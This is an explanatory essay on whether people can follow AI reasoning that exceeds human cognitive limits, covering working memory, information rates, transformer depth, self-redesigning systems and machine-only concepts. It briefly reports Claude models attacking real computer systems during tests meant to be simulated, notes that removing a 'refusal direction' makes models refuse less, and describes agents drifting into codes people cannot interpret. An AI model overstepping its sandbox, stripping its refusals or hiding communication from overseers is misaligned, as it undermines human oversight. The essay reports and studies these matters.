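# Can humans understand AI reasoning that exceeds human cognitive limits?

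## Human cognitive limits and how language models compute

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well, rather than by writing its rules by hand. Researchers must then find out what those numbers do together. How well they can do this matters for AI safety, because one way to trust an AI system is to inspect how it reaches its answers. People hold only a few things in mind at once and make deliberate decisions roughly one at a time. AI systems have different limits, and a system that could alter its own computation might extend them. Such a system might reason in ways that no person could follow, though it is a separate question whether people could still understand, or at least check, what happens inside it.

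Disagreements about both questions often stem from different views of which human cognitive abilities are limited and what a model does between receiving a question and giving an answer.

### What people can hold, relate and decide at once

The best-known measurements concern short-term memory. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) distinguished bits from chunks. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, while a chunk is a unit a person already knows as a whole, such as a familiar word. When listeners had to identify tones from larger and larger sets, the information in each judgment levelled off at about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six tones apart. Memory for lists was instead limited by the number of chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one carried.

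In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) treats Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and brings together a wide variety of data supporting a lower limit of three to five chunks. In later experiments, adults repeated the word "the" throughout each trial, which kept them from rehearsing the list. They recalled about three units, whether the units were single words or pairs of words they had learned beforehand.

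Relating items to one another is harder than holding them in mind. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring capacity by the number of variables a person has to consider jointly. If a drug works better in older patients than in younger ones, its effect depends on age, which is a two-way interaction. If the gap between old and young is also wider among women than among men, the interaction is three-way, and many readers will already want to write it down.

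In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005) asked participants to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. An interaction makes sense only when the reader considers all of its variables together, so participants had little chance to split the problem into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction participants did no better than chance. The participants were academics who regularly interpreted this type of data, according to a blog post of the time, *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), so inexperience does not explain the result. Their confidence fell too, according to the University of Queensland (2005), which also warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. Anyone who inspects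 a complicated machine runs the same risk. However, the researchers deliberately chose a kind of problem that is hard to break into parts, which is not true of a great many real problems.

Humans may also be limited to making one decision at a time. In a typical experiment, a participant hears a tone and presses one of two keys to show whether it was high or low. A moment later a letter appears, and the participant names it. The sooner the letter follows the tone, the longer the participant takes to name it, as if the choice about the letter had to wait for the choice about the tone. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites it as part of the evidence that central processing in the brain is strictly serial. The limit also appears in tasks that require no movement. Chess grandmasters, for example, consider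 candidate moves one after another, although considering them all at once would give a player a powerful advantage.

Nobody has a good explanation for this bottleneck. Meister told Scientific American that the inability to think many thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about." A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the cause. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many laboratory findings on simple decisions, and Zheng and Meister estimate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies.

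Deliberate thought, such as following an argument or checking a proof, handles only a little information at a time, but below that level the brain is massively parallel. The retina sends out about a million signals, each the result of a local computation on the image. The primary visual cortex then processes them in some 10,000 modules of about 100,000 neurons each, with each module covering a small patch of the scene. The brain relies on this parallelism because neurons are slow. A judgment that takes half a second leaves time for perhaps a hundred neural steps in a row.

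### The estimate of ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister put a number on the narrow part. The approach dates from the 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* credits Hick with an early result from 1952: reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, which implies that people gain information at a constant rate. Zheng and Meister apply the idea to whole activities. For a given task they ask which actions count as different, and how much uncertainty about those actions the person resolves each second. In symbols, the rate is

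I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here H(A) is the entropy, or average uncertainty in bits, of what the person might do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. It represents noise and is zero when someone performs without errors.

A fast typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is two words, or about ten characters, per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. This measure ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, because that does not matter to the task. The predictability of English helps the typist, who types much more slowly when the text consists of random letters.

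Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to test whether slow fingers are the cause. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, so the competitor must take in 65 bits during inspection. One record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second for perception with hardly any movement. They also survey many other activities.

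| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal | about 5 |
| Tetris at the top rank | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
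| Recognizing objects, over half a second | 30–50 |

The figures span a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is only an order of magnitude. Part of the spread comes from what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the higher figure still includes much of the redundancy of language. Their main contrast holds despite the spread, because the light-sensitive cone cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times more than a person acts on.

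The sharpest objection is that the estimate leaves out unconscious processing. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025, he and J. A. Pruszynski published a response in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, goes further and argues that the rich feedback between senses and muscles is part of conscious experience, not just the execution of decisions made elsewhere.

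Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the low figure, but only as a measure of how fast people update high-level choices, such as which face of a cube to turn next. It excludes the finger positions, grip and tactile corrections that carry out each turn. Every existing estimate also comes from people who acted through an ordinary body, so people could still have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. Jiang calls its size an empirical question. Zheng and Meister think the impression of a much richer inner life is an illusion. In their view, because a person could think any one of a thousand thoughts in the next second, it feels as though all of them were available at once.

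Sauerbrei's point has little bearing on whether people can follow a machine's reasoning, because people don't use the reflexes that prevent a fall to check a proof. Jiang's point would matter more if someone found the faster stream. But even on the strictest reading, ten bits per second describes how quickly people take in information and act on it. It doesn't limit how complicated an idea a person can grasp in a month or a career.

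### How people stretch the limits

People can remember more by grouping items into chunks, which Miller called recoding. For example, a person who translates binary digits into ordinary numerals, three at a time, turns a string of twelve digits into a string of four. The person can still hold only the same number of chunks, but each chunk contains more information. Memory champions use a more elaborate method, imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the items they want to remember along the route.

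Readers of a long essay also group ideas into chunks without noticing. They may have to keep the main premise, the point of the previous paragraph and a new fact in mind together. Once they combine these into a single chunk, they have room for the next paragraph, so they can follow an argument of any length while holding only a few items in mind at a time.

Notation lets people keep part of a problem on paper instead of in memory. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers mentally, but a schoolchild can do it on paper, because each step involves only a couple of digits and the rest are written down. Dividing work among a group also reduces how much each person has to understand. No single engineer understands every component of an airliner in detail, and engine designers can rely on a specification of the wing.

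These methods all require a problem that can be divided into parts whose connections are simple enough to state. The interaction graphs of Halford and colleagues were hard because they could not be divided this way. If the important steps in an AI system's reasoning can be, a working memory of four chunks may be enough to follow them. But if some steps depend on dozens of quantities at once, with no useful summary, people could use notation to record those steps and perhaps calculate their results without anyone understanding why they work.

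### How a language model computes

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, each of which may be a word or part of one. Software splits the input into tokens before the model processes it. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, several thousand long in large models, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention first mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "bank" are different after "river" than after "loan". A second operation then transforms each token's numbers separately. The numbers that the model computes at each layer are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the model's parameters stay fixed after training.

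After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the end of the text into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and in most language models it produces one token.

A forward pass does many calculations in parallel but relatively few in sequence. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and computes 12,288 numbers for every token at each layer. Most of the arithmetic within a layer can run in parallel, but the layers must run in order because each takes the previous layer's output as its input. GPT-3 has 96 layers with two operations each, so it does hundreds of billions of multiplications in about 200 sequential stages. Later models differ in size and detail, but this pattern remains common.

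Width helps little when each step of a problem depends on the result of the previous one. For example, each of 500 boxes might contain a card that names the next box to open. A model trying to identify the last box without a shortcut will run out of layers long before it gets there.

A model can get further by writing a chain of thought, which is text it produces for itself while working towards an answer. Once it writes down the name of the tenth box, the next forward pass starts at the first layer with that name in its input and can use every layer to follow the boxes after it. Later passes can also use activations from earlier tokens, but information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 41 and those above it can use what layer 40 computed for an earlier token, but layer 5 cannot. In an ordinary model of this design, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only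 as a written token. Long sequential reasoning therefore has to pass through text, which people can read, though the text may not accurately describe the computation behind it.

Like the human brain, a language model does a great deal of parallel work beneath a slow sequence of explicit steps, but the proportions are very different. Attention can draw on every token of an input that runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens, while a person can hold only three to five chunks in working memory. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. GPT-3's parameters, at two bytes each, fill 350 gigabytes, about 90 times as much, so nobody will understand a large model by reading its parameters one by one. People need a much shorter description, and one that keeps everything important may not exist.

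### Understanding and auditing

Researchers who look for shorter descriptions usually start with representations. A representation is a pattern of numbers inside a model that stands for something and affects what the model does. For example, a pattern counts as a representation of French if it appears in the activations whenever the input is in French, and if removing it stops the model from replying in French. The second condition excludes patterns that accompany French text but that no later layer uses.

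Understanding a representation or a step in a computation means being able to say what it stands for and predict its effect in new cases. The definition includes prediction because plausible labels are easy to find. For example, a researcher who labels a pattern "French" should also be able to predict what it will do when the input is Haitian Creole, or an English restaurant review full of French dishes.

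Auditing a system means reliably establishing whether it has a stated property, such as honesty. People can audit a system without understanding how it works, or the reverse. For example, suppose a hospital uses software to sort its list of patients by surname, and wants every list it issues to be in order with nobody missing. A clerk who knows nothing about programming can ensure this by comparing each name with the one below it, ticking off the names against the original list, and holding back any list that fails. This is a complete audit for that property, even though the clerk understands nothing about how the software sorts.

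The hospital may also want to know whether the software ever sends a copy of the list to an outside address. An engineer reads the routine that compares two surnames and understands it thoroughly. She can explain what it does and predict its result for any pair, including double-barrelled names she has never tried. But she still cannot tell whether the program sends the list out, because any of its 100,000 other lines could contain an instruction to do so on a particular date.

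The clerk had the easier job because the order of a list is visible in the list itself. Some of what people want from an AI system can be checked in the same way. For example, a proof-checking program can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, however the model produced it. Checking honesty is closer to the engineer's problem, because a false answer can look exactly like a true one. A model that has answered honestly in every test so far may still answer dishonestly in a situation nobody thought to test.

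## The view that self-redesigning systems will think beyond human reach

The argument that machines will exceed human understanding is older than language models. In the early 1960s the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called this an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought his own theory of the brain would explain part of its behaviour. He had no theory of the machines that would follow, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

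On this view, people have some hope of understanding a machine they designed themselves, but each time a machine redesigns itself or designs its successor, more of the design reflects choices that no person made. Good did not conclude that people would be completely unable to follow such machines. He wanted the machine to handle ordinary language well, so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor. He also called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

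### A mind that perceives code

Around 2000 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this idea into an outline for a design. He used the term "seed AI" for a system built to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier for humans to acquire, but their brains have stayed much the same for some fifty thousand years. A seed AI would also improve the part of itself that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do almost all the work early on, while the system only refined small parts of itself to meet targets they had set.

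People can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons, and they cannot observe how they form a concept or direct their attention. They are also poorly equipped to read programs. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex who must put down one dot at a time. He proposed giving a machine a sense for code, which he called a codic cortex. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) meant the analogy with vision to be exact. People see the sharp edge of a knife before they think about what the knife is for, and a codic cortex would likewise pick out small features of a program, then larger ones, before the machine deliberately thought about the program's purpose.

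*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) compares recognizing equivalent programs to recognizing colors. A blue object reflects different light under a yellow lamp than under a red one, but people see it as blue both times. Similarly, two programs can produce the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, by different methods, one running a loop and the other repeatedly calling itself. A human programmer has to work out that the two programs do the same job, while a system with a codic cortex would see it immediately.

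Sotala lists other advantages of a mind that runs on a computer. Even a 10 percent lead in speed adds up to more than an extra month of thinking each year. More parallel hardware might not make the mind faster, but it could act like a larger working memory, letting the mind weigh more considerations in each decision. The mind could also rewrite its own algorithms, or try changes on thousands of copies of itself and keep the changes that passed its tests. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, which reproduces a passage from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, warns that people may be unable to form any intuitive sense of what such a mind could do. But people can sometimes follow the results of an ability they can't imagine. Most chess players can't imagine evaluating a position the way the strongest programs do, yet they can play through a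 program's winning line and often see why it works.

### The hundred-step estimate

Serial depth is the number of steps in a computation that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. It is the easiest of these advantages to quantify. In 1982, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard estimated that a quick judgment takes about a hundred neural steps. They divided a typical reaction time, a few hundred milliseconds, by the few milliseconds a neuron takes to respond to its inputs and pass on a signal.

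*Computing with structured connectionist networks* treats this "hundred-step rule" as a major constraint on any computational model of behaviour, because the best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were far less general. The same timing argument shows that one neuron can send another at most a few bits. The brain therefore cannot pass complicated structures around and must keep most of what it knows in the pattern of connections between neurons.

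In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon cited the estimate that a brain cannot quickly perform a computation requiring more than about a hundred sequential operations. They counted this limit among the reasons to expect machines to surpass people, suggesting that a mind able to run longer sequences might do some tasks more efficiently and precisely. The limit applies to a single reaction, and a person who thinks for longer can perform more operations.

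A rough comparison shows how many more. Suppose a language model has 100 layers and writes a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article. Because each forward pass needs the token before it, the longest path through the whole computation is

100 layers × 10,000 tokens = 1,000,000 layers in sequence

A brain that takes a hundred neural steps in half a second needs 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, to take a million. A model that writes 100 tokens per second finishes a million steps in 100 seconds, which is 50 times as fast.

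The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many neural steps equal one layer. A layer combines thousands of numbers with high precision, while a neural step sends only a few bits along each connection but involves billions of neurons at once. The model's path also narrows after every token, because the token that returns to the bottom layer carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Many of the million layers may only settle the wording. One deliberate human thought takes many neural steps, so a person reasoning consciously through the same material would need more than 83 minutes.

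Even if this estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the range would be about 8 minutes to 14 hours, and people routinely concentrate on a problem for that long, if not all in one day. To exceed the number of neural steps in an 80-year life, the model would have to write a single chain of about 5 billion tokens, which would take 19 months at the same speed.

Precision may matter more than speed. Someone who makes random mistakes at a rate of one per 1,000 steps has about one chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000 steps without an error. At a rate of one per million, the chance is 99 percent. People compensate by writing their steps down and checking them, which takes more time but doesn't require greater mental capacity.

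*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a speed superintelligence as one that could do what a human does, but faster. A slower mind can retrace the path of such a system if it has a record of the steps. People can also divide the checking among themselves. Sotala points out that an organisation gains parallel speed by adding members but gains no serial speed, and he cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from n workers as

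1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

where f is the fraction of the job that the workers can share out. If they can share out 95 percent of it, a thousand of them finish about 20 times as fast as one, and adding more barely helps. Producing a long chain of reasoning is mostly serial work, but checking it need not be. In the puzzle of the 500 boxes, nobody can open the last box before learning its name from the card in the one before. Once somebody has written down the whole list of names, however, 500 people can each open one box and confirm what its card says.

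The ability to reason through more steps in sequence therefore only makes a machine faster and more precise than people. To conclude that its reasoning would be beyond human reach, proponents of this view must also claim that people cannot break some reasoning into pieces small enough to follow.

### Whether all reasoning comes in human-sized pieces

Taken literally, that premise is false for any system that runs on a digital computer. Every computation on such a machine consists of operations on a few binary digits, each simple enough for a child to carry out, but there are too many for a person to work through. GPT-3 does roughly 175 billion multiplications for a single token, which would take a person more than 5,000 years at one per second without stopping. Completing them would show the person which token GPT-3 produces but wouldn't explain why it produces that token.

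A more useful version of the premise is that some reasoning cannot be divided into pieces small enough to hold in mind, few enough to get through and meaningful enough to explain the result. One mathematical proof comes close to an example. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether one could colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Their computer search found that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not from 1 to 7,825. The proof of impossibility takes up about 200 terabytes. Each step is elementary and a simple program can check them all, so people have excellent grounds for believing the result, but nobody can say what is special about 7,825 except that the search failed there.

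A long failure to find a short proof or explanation does not establish that none exists, because no general method can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object. On the other hand, most objects have no short description, because there are far fewer short strings of binary digits than long ones. Fewer than one long string in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself. If a model's computations resembled random strings, nearly all of them would lack a short description. They do not resemble random strings, because training rewards a model for finding regularities in its data, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. Only research on actual models can establish how much of their computation people could compress in this way.

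The premise has some support from the study by Halford and colleagues, whose participants could not understand five-way interactions. If an important step in a machine's reasoning depended on an interaction among 50 variables, people might be able to calculate its result in each case but still be unable to say what it represented. They would then meet only half of the definition of understanding.

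Yudkowsky argued that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. A troop of chimpanzees could not follow a proof however finely they divided the work, so adding minds does not always make up for a difference in the kind of mind. The comparison is weaker as evidence about people and machines, because people, unlike chimpanzees, have written notation and can hand one another partly finished arguments. It is also disputed whether a redesigned machine would use concepts that have no human counterpart.

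The premise is thus possible and in some cases plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it for a step in an AI system's reasoning.

### What restructuring one's own computation can mean

Good and Yudkowsky wrote about hypothetical machines. Current systems change their own computation in several ways, which differ in how deep the change goes and how much of it people can read.

The mildest change is to spend more steps by writing a longer chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a model for correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, without prescribing how long it should reason. As training went on, the model wrote longer chains of thought, and its score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Those additional steps were text, but looped models add steps that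 leave no text behind, by passing activations through the same layers several times before producing a token.

A model can also write and run programs, which moves part of the work from its layers into code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions are changed further. One of its programs sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the family of models on which AlphaEvolve ran, and shortened that training by about 1 percent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite the program around its language model, including its tools and working procedures. The share of problems it solved on a benchmark of real software faults rose from 20 to 50 percent, though the language model did not change. Models now routinely write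 code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

A model redesigns itself more deeply when it changes its own parameters, because this alters the computation inside each forward pass. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write notes on a passage and then trained it on those notes. It then answered 47 percent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. After a series of such updates, it began to forget what it had learned from earlier passages. The researchers designed the training procedure, and the model supplied only the training material. People can read the notes but can't tell from them how the training changed the parameters.

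The nearest thing to Good's scenario is a system that designs its successor's architecture. Liu, Nan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, had language models propose, program and test new designs in 1,773 experiments. They reported that 106 designs outperformed existing human-made ones. All were variants of one known idea, a form of attention that needs less computation, and the tests used small models, so it is uncertain whether the gains would carry over to large ones.

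Designing a full successor involves much more than architecture. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* described systems that helped with writing code, analysing papers and generating training data but struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks. That description has dated quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

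Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for the index, as it acknowledges, and people supervised the work that Claude led. The figure covers research and development as a whole, so it does not show how much of that work changed a model's design, and it does not measure how well Anthropic's staff understood the results. A small outside test by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had less favourable results. It gave agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected the results in both cases.

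Yudkowsky described a stage in which an AI does a significant part of the programming but human creativity still determines almost all of the overall progress. The public evidence fits that stage better than his later one, in which a system that improves itself can then find further improvements that were not visible before.

The pace of redesign also matters, because people need time to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Sotala warned that if minds are easy to modify, people's assumptions about them may go out of date faster than people can revise them. Estimates of the pace vary widely. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the idea of self-improving systems quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that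 growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth could still be faster than exponential. The result depends heavily on the generation time, the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop. If that is a week, researchers have a week to examine each new system before its successor arrives.

### Whether a redesigned system would stay readable

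Self-redesign could also make a system easier to understand. Sotala observes that developers can deliberately build an artificial mind to be easy to understand and modify, and that it might even read its own design documents. Many of the advantages he lists depend on the mind understanding its own workings, because otherwise it could not identify which changes would help. A seed AI would therefore have a reason to keep its design orderly, which might also make it easier for people to understand.

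In one modest example, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google adopted it partly because it was a short piece of code that engineers could read, predict and debug. If a system redesigned itself to do more of its reasoning in programs like this one and less in its parameters, people would understand it better than before.

However, a system can also improve itself without understanding itself. A mind could test thousands of altered copies of itself and keep the best one without knowing why it did best, and the process would leave no explanation for anyone else. Ordinary training already works in much this way. A design that is orderly to a machine with a codic cortex may also look disordered to a person. Even readable code explains little when most of what a system knows is stored elsewhere. A few hundred lines are enough to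 define the architecture of a language model, and a competent programmer can understand all of them without learning what the model's billions of parameters do. An AI could therefore design a clear architecture for its successor without making the successor's parameters any easier to understand.

Making reasoning readable can also lower a model's performance. An early version of DeepSeek's model mixed languages within its chains of thought, which made them hard to follow. The company added a reward for keeping to one language. Its researchers found that this slightly lowered the model's scores, but they accepted the loss so that people could read the text. A system that redesigned itself only to score higher would have no reason to accept that loss unless people made readability one of its targets.

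## The view that some machine concepts have no human counterpart

People might be unable to follow an AI system's reasoning, even if it took only a few orderly steps, because those steps used concepts that people don't have. On this view, extra time or a better record of the steps would not solve the problem.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. It calls these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for a stranger. The claim is narrower than saying that AI is strange, because people could still describe in familiar terms a model that outperformed them, pursued goals they disliked or proposed research that nobody would have thought of.

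The paper divides everything a particular model represents and uses, M, into two parts. H contains the representations that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them, such as location or sentiment, and X contains the rest:

X = M \ H

This defines X without showing that it contains anything.

This view depends largely on what "adequately" means. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, but English speakers can easily see the difference, so people can have a concept without having a word for it. People can also acquire concepts they once lacked. Nobody in 1700 had the concept of an electron, but students now learn it at school. Here, a machine-only concept is a distinction that a model uses but that people currently have no concept for. Pierucci and colleagues sometimes make the stronger claim that such distinctions may be unavailable to human cognition,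 but they also hope that researchers will eventually understand some of them.

### Finding a representation without knowing what it means

The paper separates identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can say how to locate it, reproduce its pattern of activity and change it with consistent effects. They have interpreted it when they can say which distinction it encodes.

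Researchers can often tell both what a pattern in a model's activations does and what it represents. In several models, they found a direction in the activations (a fixed proportion in which to raise some numbers and lower others) that controls refusal. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer requests, and adding it made them refuse more. With a xeno-representation, researchers might know just as much about where the pattern occurs and what it does, but be unable to say what the inputs that trigger it have in common.

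The Principal Odor Map is a partial precedent for machine concepts with no human counterpart. It is a neural model's arrangement of odour molecules in a learned space, and researchers can use it without having a name for each of its dimensions. The map helps predict how people perceive smells, and also how distantly related animals respond to them in their receptors, brains and behaviour.

Someone in this position can make predictions only within the range they have tested, and prediction is only half of understanding. That ability may still be enough to control the representation.

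### Whether researchers find human concepts because they look for them

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, keep finding familiar concepts such as truth, sentiment and political perspective. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of the methods they use. A common tool is the probe, a small program trained to detect a property in a model's activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher labels statements as true or false and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. A probe trained this way can only detect properties that someone has labeled.

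They compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a vast universe has shown no sign of other civilisations. Models have an enormous range of possible representations, yet researchers report almost nothing unfamiliar. This is less puzzling if their methods mostly detect concepts people can already name. Friedman and Duede (2026) similarly observe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for looking inside models typically map their findings onto everyday psychological categories such as belief and desire.

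The writer Sean Goedecke points out that researchers limit a probe's power so that it can't compute the property itself, and then strengthen or weaken the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. These precautions prevent researchers from reporting a concept that the model lacks, but they don't reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

This criticism applies less to methods that start without labels. A sparse autoencoder, for example, splits activations into many features, each active on only a few inputs, and people try to name the features afterwards. Pierucci and colleagues object that researchers still often judge such methods by how many features they can name. But the unnamed features remain in the results for anyone to study.

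Because the search is biased, finding few unfamiliar concepts is weak evidence that models have only human ones. The bias is not evidence that models have other concepts, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap between human and model concepts, because models learn mostly from text that people wrote.

### Three tests for a candidate

They propose that a candidate should have three properties:

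- Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
- Changing it alters the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or unstable answers, while the structure itself stays stable.

The paper also sensibly recommends comparing the effect of changing the candidate with that of changing a random direction by the same amount, since any large disturbance can alter a model's output. It recommends testing the effect on fresh data too, because someone who searches through thousands of patterns will find a striking one by luck.

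The requirement that interpretation fail is the hardest to assess, because the interpreters may be at fault. Models can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, so a method could pick out a pattern that mixes two ordinary features, such as one for legal Latin and one for oven temperatures. The pattern could recur reliably and affect the output, and people would disagree about its meaning even though they understand both features. Before calling it a machine-only concept, researchers would have to try splitting it into simpler parts.

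Pierucci and colleagues present no candidate that has passed these tests, and they describe their catalogue of examples as hypothetical. One entry, the "echoid", would make distant words more likely to share a feature of spelling, an effect people could describe completely. Another, the "latent attractor", would draw the activations from apparently unrelated inputs towards the same region for no reason anyone could identify. Pierucci and colleagues also discuss incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests that were meant to be simulated, and say these should not count as evidence of a xeno-representation.

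A more detailed example is a hypothetical feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids its expected ending, a legal exception that changes how a rule applies, and a late branch in a program that changes its result. "Violated expectation" would describe the feature only roughly, but the list gives a reader some idea of it, and more examples might sharpen that idea. If a person can learn the distinction from examples, people can understand it even though it is new to them.

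### Why a model might form such concepts

There is no confirmed case of such a concept, so the argument rests on reasons to expect one. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), gives three. First, there may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and human needs and brains may have determined which one people use. Second, some unfamiliar concepts may be more useful than human ones for a given task. Third, the world's basic structure may differ greatly from how human concepts represent it, in which case a system that modelled the world more accurately would move further from those concepts.

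The essay argues that alien concepts are more likely in some domains than in others. An advanced system is unlikely to adopt them for things like dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to pick out a dog than by the features people use. New concepts are very likely, according to the essay, in mathematics and fundamental physics, where people have often replaced their own. It also predicts them in specialised activities. Nobody would have needed the concept of a pawn before chess was invented, and a system working in a new domain might similarly invent concepts for it.

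Training AI systems to cooperate could also push them toward concepts that people don't share. In experiments that Pierucci and colleagues cite, artificial agents rewarded for completing a shared task developed codes that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. Other agents began with human language and drifted away from it when their reward depended only on the task. A code that is hard to interpret can still express ordinary concepts. However, Pierucci and colleagues also cite evidence that such codes can reshape the agents' internal representations, which might then reflect what is useful to other agents instead of what people recognize.

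These are reasons to look. Whether the concepts of stronger models really move away from human ones is a matter for measurement.

### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue formally that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than people could ever describe. The argument concerns cardinality, the mathematical term for the size of a set. It starts from the model's state at one point in a forward pass, given by m activations:

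z = (z₁, z₂, …, zₘ)

If each activation can be any real number, the set Z of possible states is infinite. Every property corresponds to a subset of Z, namely the states that have that property. One example of a property is that the activation along the refusal direction exceeds a given threshold.

People describe properties in finite strings of symbols, whether words, equations or computer code. One could list all such strings by length, with strings of the same length in alphabetical order. Each string would have a numbered place on the list, so the set of strings is countable. Each string describes at most one property, so people can describe at most countably many properties.

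The properties themselves are not countable. Suppose someone claims to have listed them all as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Take an endless sequence of different states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and define a new property D as follows:

sₙ has D exactly when sₙ does not have Pₙ

D differs from P₁ on the state s₁, from P₂ on s₂, and so on down the list, so D is not on the list. Any other list also omits some property, for the same reason. This is a form of Cantor's theorem, and it implies that some properties of the model's states have no finite description.

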